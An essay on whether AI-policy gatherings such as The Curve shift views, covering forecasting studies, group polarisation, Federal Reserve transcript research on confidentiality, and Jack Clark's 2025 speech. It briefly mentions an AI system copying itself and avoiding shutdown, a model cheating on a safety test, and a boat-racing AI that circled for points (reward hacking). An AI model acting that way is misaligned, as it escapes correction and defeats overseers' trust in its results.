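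One of their examples shows how small the effects are. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. She will raise her estimate to about 3.4% if it happens and lower it to about 0.4% if it doesn't. (Weighted by their chances, the two must average 1%, or she should already have changed her estimate.) For a worried participant who starts at 25%, the answer to a similar question of his own might lower his estimate to about 6% or raise it to about 30%. For at least half the people on each side, their best question was roughly this informative. Even if both answers moved the two towards each other, he would still think the risk almost twice as high as she did.

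One of the best questions for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The worried group would be reassured if years passed without one. On average, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

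The two sides were mostly waiting for different evidence. The worried participants cared about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress at many tasks explained little of their disagreement. That is discouraging for The Curve, where guests spend much of the weekend debating how quickly AI will improve. If the guests are at all like the study's participants, most of those debates won't change their views on the danger.

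Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The researchers thought this was probably because people assume a trusted colleague who changes her mind has seen new evidence, though it could also be conformity. Either way, a safety researcher may listen more to another safety researcher who has doubts than to the best speaker from the opposing camp.

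Talking did reveal agreement that the headline figures did not show. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median worrier gave 88%. For a wider set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptic gave a 30% chance and the worrier 40%. Much of the dispute was about speed. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

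Scientists who run experiments with their intellectual opponents report something similar. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. These are self-reports, but they fit the 2023 study better than they fit the idea that one side wins.

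### Closer without a debate

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, from 339 experts. It found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and that the four professions hardly differed. So inviting both engineers and policy staff to a gathering will not necessarily bring in different opinions.

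The individual experts still disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter thought drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%. Across all the questions, disagreement between people accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts. The other 49% came from each person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if discussion brought everyone to the same view.

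In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Nine months earlier, the experts' average had been 7.86 and the superforecasters' 7.50. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the averages had risen to 8.06 and 7.89 among people who answered both times. The gap had halved without anyone bringing the two groups together to debate. The most likely reason is progress in AI, which was still outpacing forecasts. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

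Experts and superforecasters also gave similar estimates of the danger from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

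The newer panel does not show that the dispute of 2022 is over. It includes many economists and other experts who never belonged to the worried camp, and an accident that kills 50 people is far less serious than extinction. The survey on risks also closed in June, before the Hugging Face hack became public. If the sceptics of 2023 meant what they said about real demonstrations, the hack should have moved some of them more than eight weeks of conversation did.

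### When like-minded people talk

Both of the institute's debates brought opponents together, but the critics worry about gatherings where most people already lean the same way. After a discussion, members of a like-minded group usually hold a more extreme version of their original view, an effect psychologists call *group polarisation*. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students who liked Charles de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and that their dislike of Americans also grew.

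In 2005 Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein tested the idea again with 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups of people from the same city discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups generally moved to the left and the Colorado Springs groups to the right. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

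One common explanation is that most of the arguments guests hear favor one side. Suppose six guests each expect AI to transform the economy, and each has a different reason. After an hour, every guest has heard five new reasons to believe it and perhaps one reason to doubt it. It is sensible for them to become more confident after hearing this, but they have heard a poor sample of the arguments. The other common explanation is that people like to be at least as committed as those around them. A guest who considered herself unusually worried may find that she is only average, and take a stronger position.

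A *deliberative poll* is designed to avoid this. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, developed the method in the late 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, then send participants briefing papers that people on opposing sides have checked for balance. They randomly assign participants to small moderated discussion groups. Participants also question experts who disagree with each other, then answer the original survey again.

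In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas to discuss five national issues, including immigration and health care, over a long weekend. A comparison group stayed at home and answered the same questions. Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, and came to dislike each other less. Since the participants got a mixed group, balanced papers and a moderator all at once, we can't tell which mattered most.

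The worriers and sceptics of 2023 also had a mixed group and moderators, but they barely changed their views. Unlike the Texas voters, they had already thought hard about the question, and some worked on it for a living. Most voters have never studied the details of immigration policy, so a good briefing can change their answers. Many guests at The Curve are more like those forecasters, with published opinions to defend. The guests most likely to leave with different views are those who, like the voters, are new to the subject, such as a state legislator or union official who has just started to think about AI. How their views change may depend on what most of the people around them believe.

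### The pins at The Curve

The pin-board at the 2025 conference gives some idea of what those people believe. Like the institute's surveys, it used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Almost every pin was at 9 or 10, apart from one the organiser had placed at 8.

In the 2026 survey, by contrast, 53% of the experts who had also answered in 2025 rated level 8 the most likely. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the survey question was about 2040, and a guest could expect AI to reach 8 by then and 10 eventually. Guests could also see the existing pins before adding their own, which may have discouraged some from choosing a 7.

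On the importance of AI, The Curve is much more like the like-minded Boulder groups than a deliberative poll. Its convenor selects guests who expect AI to be transformative, and nobody sends them a balanced briefing or assigns them to groups. The guests are far more divided on policy, and sessions such as Kapoor and Kokotajlo's resemble the part of a deliberative poll in which rival experts answer questions. If the Colorado results carry over, a weekend there will make guests more certain that AI will be transformative but leave them about as divided over what to do. In 2026, several speakers agreed that AI capability may need a limit. This could be an early sign of group polarisation on policy as well, but the Hugging Face hack would explain it equally well.

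The board recorded opinions only once, so it can't show whether the discussions made the group extreme or it started out that way. The organisers could test this by asking guests the same few questions in private on Friday afternoon and again on Sunday evening, and asking them on the same days of people who were accepted but could not come. If the guests' answers moved towards 10 over the weekend and the absentees' did not, that would support the critics.

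## What confidentiality does to the discussion

What guests say at a gathering depends partly on who may quote them afterwards. Defenders of confidentiality think that people who answer to an employer or to voters will depart from their official positions only if nobody can attribute their remarks to them. Critics think that unattributed talk lets powerful people influence policy without having to answer for it.

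An executive might speak more frankly in private and also escape responsibility for the result, so both sides could be right. They disagree about how much candour confidentiality adds and how much it matters that the speaker isn't named. If an engineer describes how a model cheated on a safety test, rival labs can look for the same behaviour in their own models without knowing who she is. But if an executive says his company could live with a cap on AI capability, the remark is of little use to anyone who doesn't know which company he means.

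### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The best evidence on candour comes from the 19-member committee that sets US interest rates. From the 1970s, Federal Reserve staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Before recording over the tapes, the staff typed up almost every word and filed a copy. Members thought the staff simply erased the tapes.

In October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members of its policy committee learned on a conference call that transcripts of their meetings existed. Chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publishing such records would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members expected that whatever they said from then on would be released the same way.

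Researchers have nearly complete records of the same people talking before and after they learned that the public would read their words. Until then, members had worked under something like the Chatham House Rule, because the public got a summary of the discussion but did not learn who said what.

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it. They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also measured how much of each member's speech went to each topic, using a program that identifies topics by grouping words that tend to occur together. They analysed two parts of the meeting separately. In the first, members gave a view of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with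 much less preparation.

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because President Clinton also appointed more academic economists and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which might have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans among the 19 members serving in late 1993. Publicity should affect newcomers most, because veterans of the Fed already have reputations, while newcomers have more to gain from seeming expert and more to lose from seeming foolish. Changes that affected all the members equally would not affect this comparison.

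| Measure | Part of the meeting | Change for all members | Extra change for newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers mentioned | Economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers mentioned | Policy | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made | Policy | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | Policy | −29% | −52% |

The last column compares a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed. All the figures are percentages of the average before November 1993.

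Newcomers seem to have prepared better. They used more figures, and in the discussion of the economy they raised a wider range of subjects. But they conformed more in the policy discussion, where they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept to the subjects their colleagues were discussing. They also became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposal.

Some of these percentages make small changes sound large. The average member went from asking about 1.4 questions in each policy discussion to asking about one. The effect on dissent was only 3.5%, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40. But when they pretended that the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no differences between newcomers and veterans, so the real differences are unlikely to have continued an older trend.

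To find out which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues borrowed an idea from how search engines rank web pages. They treated a member as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later took up the subjects that member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan, so they concluded that better preparation probably outweighed the conformity. But their method measures which subjects people discussed, and a committee can spend more time on a newcomer's subject without making a better decision. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show that interest-rate policy improved.

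### Later checks on the Fed result

Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit (2024), in *Robust machine learning algorithms for text analysis*, found that several different sets of topics can fit the same transcripts equally well, so the results of the topic-sorting method may depend on the assumptions a researcher starts with. In the Fed transcripts, the committee's discussion of the economy became about 31% more concentrated on a few topics after 1993 under the usual assumptions, and about 23% to 34% more concentrated under the alternatives they considered. That finding is therefore fairly robust, although some other measures were less so. Their check covers the committee as a whole and provides little evidence about newcomers.

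*Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) estimates disagreement with an index based on the language people use when they formally dissent. The average index value in the transcripts fell from 0.43 to 0.24 after 1993. The discovery of the transcripts may explain only part of this fall, since disagreement was declining from the early 1980s to the early 2000s anyway.

The remaining disagreement predicted economic growth at least as well as before. It may have predicted growth better, but the estimates for the earlier period are too imprecise to tell. This would make sense if members had stopped raising their weaker objections and prepared their stronger ones more carefully.

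### How far this applies to AI gatherings

Junior employees of frontier labs, who have more to fear from being quoted than a company's founder does, are probably the guests most like the Fed's newcomers. A young researcher whom a journalist can quote may check her figures before she speaks, but she may also skip the naive question that would have shown a legislator what the labs don't know.

The Fed study probably understates how much publicity would inhibit people at a conference. Committee members' words weren't made public for five years, but a remark at The Curve could be on X within minutes. Members also had to take part, while a lab executive who dislikes being quoted can stay away or send someone from the communications team.

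Confidentiality does not guarantee candour either. Fed members were talking to a small group of colleagues they knew well, whereas guests at The Curve are talking to competitors, officials and strangers, any of whom might break the Rule. The session on White House policy that Mowshowitz attended in 2025, for example, was cautious.

### Clark's speech and the White House

Jack Clark of Anthropic gave the closing speech at The Curve in October 2025 and then published it in his newsletter as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He described today's AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said that Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed aware that it was a tool. He also recalled a 2016 experiment in which he and Dario Amodei watched an AI system play a boat-racing game. The system never finished the race because it scored more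 by driving in circles and repeatedly setting the boat on fire. Clark thought that getting a chatbot to be helpful was still the same kind of problem.

Clark used the speech partly to argue against keeping such talk private. He said the debate about AI was moving from elites, including his audience, to the public, and that AI companies should share their worries with far more people "beyond these venues". He wanted the companies to listen to unions and religious leaders, and he urged the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models.

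David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that this brought an existing cold war between the company and the administration into the open. Drawing on many years of judging what companies say, Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere, and that the two sides really disagreed about what the technology would become. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere, but thought the company was hypocritical because its own work on AI made it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

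Amodei answered with a public statement about how much of the administration's AI policy Anthropic supported. The quarrel also strained the truce Leicht had hoped for after the conference.

It is hard to attribute much more than this to the speech. The feud predated the conference, and Sacks could have made the same accusation on another occasion. No bill is known to have changed because of the exchange.

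Readers could judge the accusation for themselves. They could see that the rules Clark asked for would also apply to Anthropic, and they could infer that disclosure rules cost a large company relatively little, which supports Sacks's view. If Clark had given the same speech under the Chatham House Rule, Sacks could not have replied to him by name, and readers would not have known that the speaker had a financial interest.

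But a speaker who publishes a speech still chooses what to include. Clark added a note on one audience question, about whether his fears depended on AI being conscious. He left out his suggestion of a liability shield, which Pariser reported and which would have been the best material for Sacks. An open session with independent reporters can therefore reveal more than a transcript the speaker releases.

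The White House adviser's attack on Clark is likely to inhibit other people more than Clark, who was back on The Curve's speaker list a year later. A lab employee who watched the attack might decide to say less at the next conference, much as the Fed's newcomers asked fewer questions.

### Newton's unnamed speakers

Readers learned within two days that several speakers at the 2026 conference had suggested limits on AI capability, because Newton could report the idea without naming the speakers. He could have reported nothing if the sessions had been off the record, but the speakers might not have raised the idea in public sessions.

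However, the speakers gave few details. Newton had to use public remarks by AI executives and company policies to guess what a limit might mean. He suggested that it could involve restricting the use of frontier models for AI research or the number of copies of itself a system may run. If a speaker had been named, another journalist could have asked her which she meant.

Newton also got the impression that the speakers thought no existing proposal was enough, including a "morally binding" safety accord that AI leaders had signed with the president the week before. Readers cannot tell whether any of the speakers had signed it. If one had, the public would have good reason to want to know, because that person would have endorsed the accord in public and called it inadequate in private. In this case the critics have a stronger argument than the defenders, even if the speakers would not have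 said it on the record.

Without names, it is also hard to tell how many people expressed a view. Pariser quotes a lab leader who had become much more worried about losing control of AI. This may be one of Newton's speakers, so a reader of both accounts can't tell whether they heard from one worried person or several.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to hold people accountable for their forecasts. Pariser names Helen Toner, who guessed that a basic form of superintelligence might be 5 to 10 years away, so anyone can hold her to that in 2036. He does not name the lab employee who compared the moment to December 2019, just before Covid spread around the world, so that person's reputation as a forecaster won't suffer if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

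Newton begins his column by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so readers know more about his ties to the labs than about those of the people he reported on.

### The press rules at The Curve

The Curve's sessions vary in how confidential they are. Besides the track under the Chatham House Rule, there are sessions that the organisers record and others that they don't, according to the event's website. Journalists can attend whether or not they plan to write about the event.

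Letting speakers choose between these formats is sensible, because they can present prepared arguments on camera and try out half-formed ideas in private. But it gives the choice to the person with the most to hide. An executive can praise his company's safety plan in a recorded session and admit its weaknesses only in the confidential track, where the public won't hear them.

The journalists wear press badges, so guests know when they are talking to a reporter. The badges are less useful than at a conventional conference because so many other guests publish. Clark has a widely read newsletter, and an official who is careful around people with badges could still end up in a guest's blog post.

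Writers also interpret the Rule differently. Pariser described his unnamed speakers as a "lab leader" or a "lab employee", while Newton called his only "speakers". The Rule protects a speaker's affiliation as well as their identity, and it is debatable whether a type of employer counts as an affiliation. The organisers could settle this by telling speakers in advance that writers may give their general role. Readers would then know whether a call for limits came from people the limits would apply to.

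### Ways to disclose more

Naming the funders reduces candour the least, because it reveals nothing that anyone said. The Curve has sold sponsors time on the programme, so the organisers could print each sponsor's name beside the session it paid for. They could also ask speakers to state their financial interests at the start, as Newton does. Some donors might give only anonymously, but a gathering that hopes to influence legislators has a weak case for taking their money.

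Full guest lists are harder to publish because the Rule forbids guests from revealing who else was there. A convenor who wants to publish one should tell people before they accept. The Curve names many of its speakers but not the rest of its guests. Critics could use a complete list to check who had access to a legislator, but it would also make people quoted without their names easier to identify. The Curve's 2026 speaker list had ten people from frontier labs, so anyone who read about a "lab leader" there could narrow the possibilities to a few names. At a dinner for twelve, there might be only one. For small meetings, a convenor could instead publish the number of guests from each type of employer.

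The Fed's minutes offer some evidence that summaries without names can be useful. They come out three weeks after each meeting and describe the range of views and how widely members held them, usually without saying who held which. Ortiz and Rodrigo tested whether the minutes improved forecasts of economic growth that already used 123 public data series. Adding the disagreement they found in the minutes made the forecasts 4% to 6% more accurate on their measure, while adding the committee's official growth projections and its stated view of the risks did not improve them.

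If the same is true of AI gatherings, a convenor should report what the guests disagreed about. Most convenors that publish anything publish agreed principles or a joint statement, which is the part that added nothing at the Fed. A useful summary might include the fact that four of seven lab employees in a session favoured a capability limit, and the reasons of the three who did not. But Fed staff write the minutes of an official body whose members are publicly known, while a private convenor has an interest in making its own event look successful. It would therefore help to let a sceptical guest check the draft.

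Delayed release works poorly for AI discussions. The Fed's five-year delay would be far too long for guests who expect AI to start taking over AI research within months, and even a one-year delay could outlast the debate on a bill. A shorter delay would inform the public sooner but would presumably make speakers more cautious, since even a five-year delay changed how Fed members behaved. Stored recordings can also come out early, and speakers may not know they exist, as when the Fed's members thought there was no record.

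Hansen and colleagues prefer the Bank of England's arrangement. Its interest-rate committee met for two days. Members discussed freely on the first day, and each gave a prepared explanation of their position on the second. In 2015 the Bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years and to keep the first day private. Members could think aloud and change their minds, but each still had to defend a conclusion on the record.

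The Curve's open and confidential sessions look similar, except that speakers in the confidential track don't have to take a public position afterwards. A convenor could require one in the cases that matter most. Guests could still speak freely in private, but anyone who urged a legislator there to adopt a particular rule would have to publish the proposal under their own name before the legislator put it in a bill.
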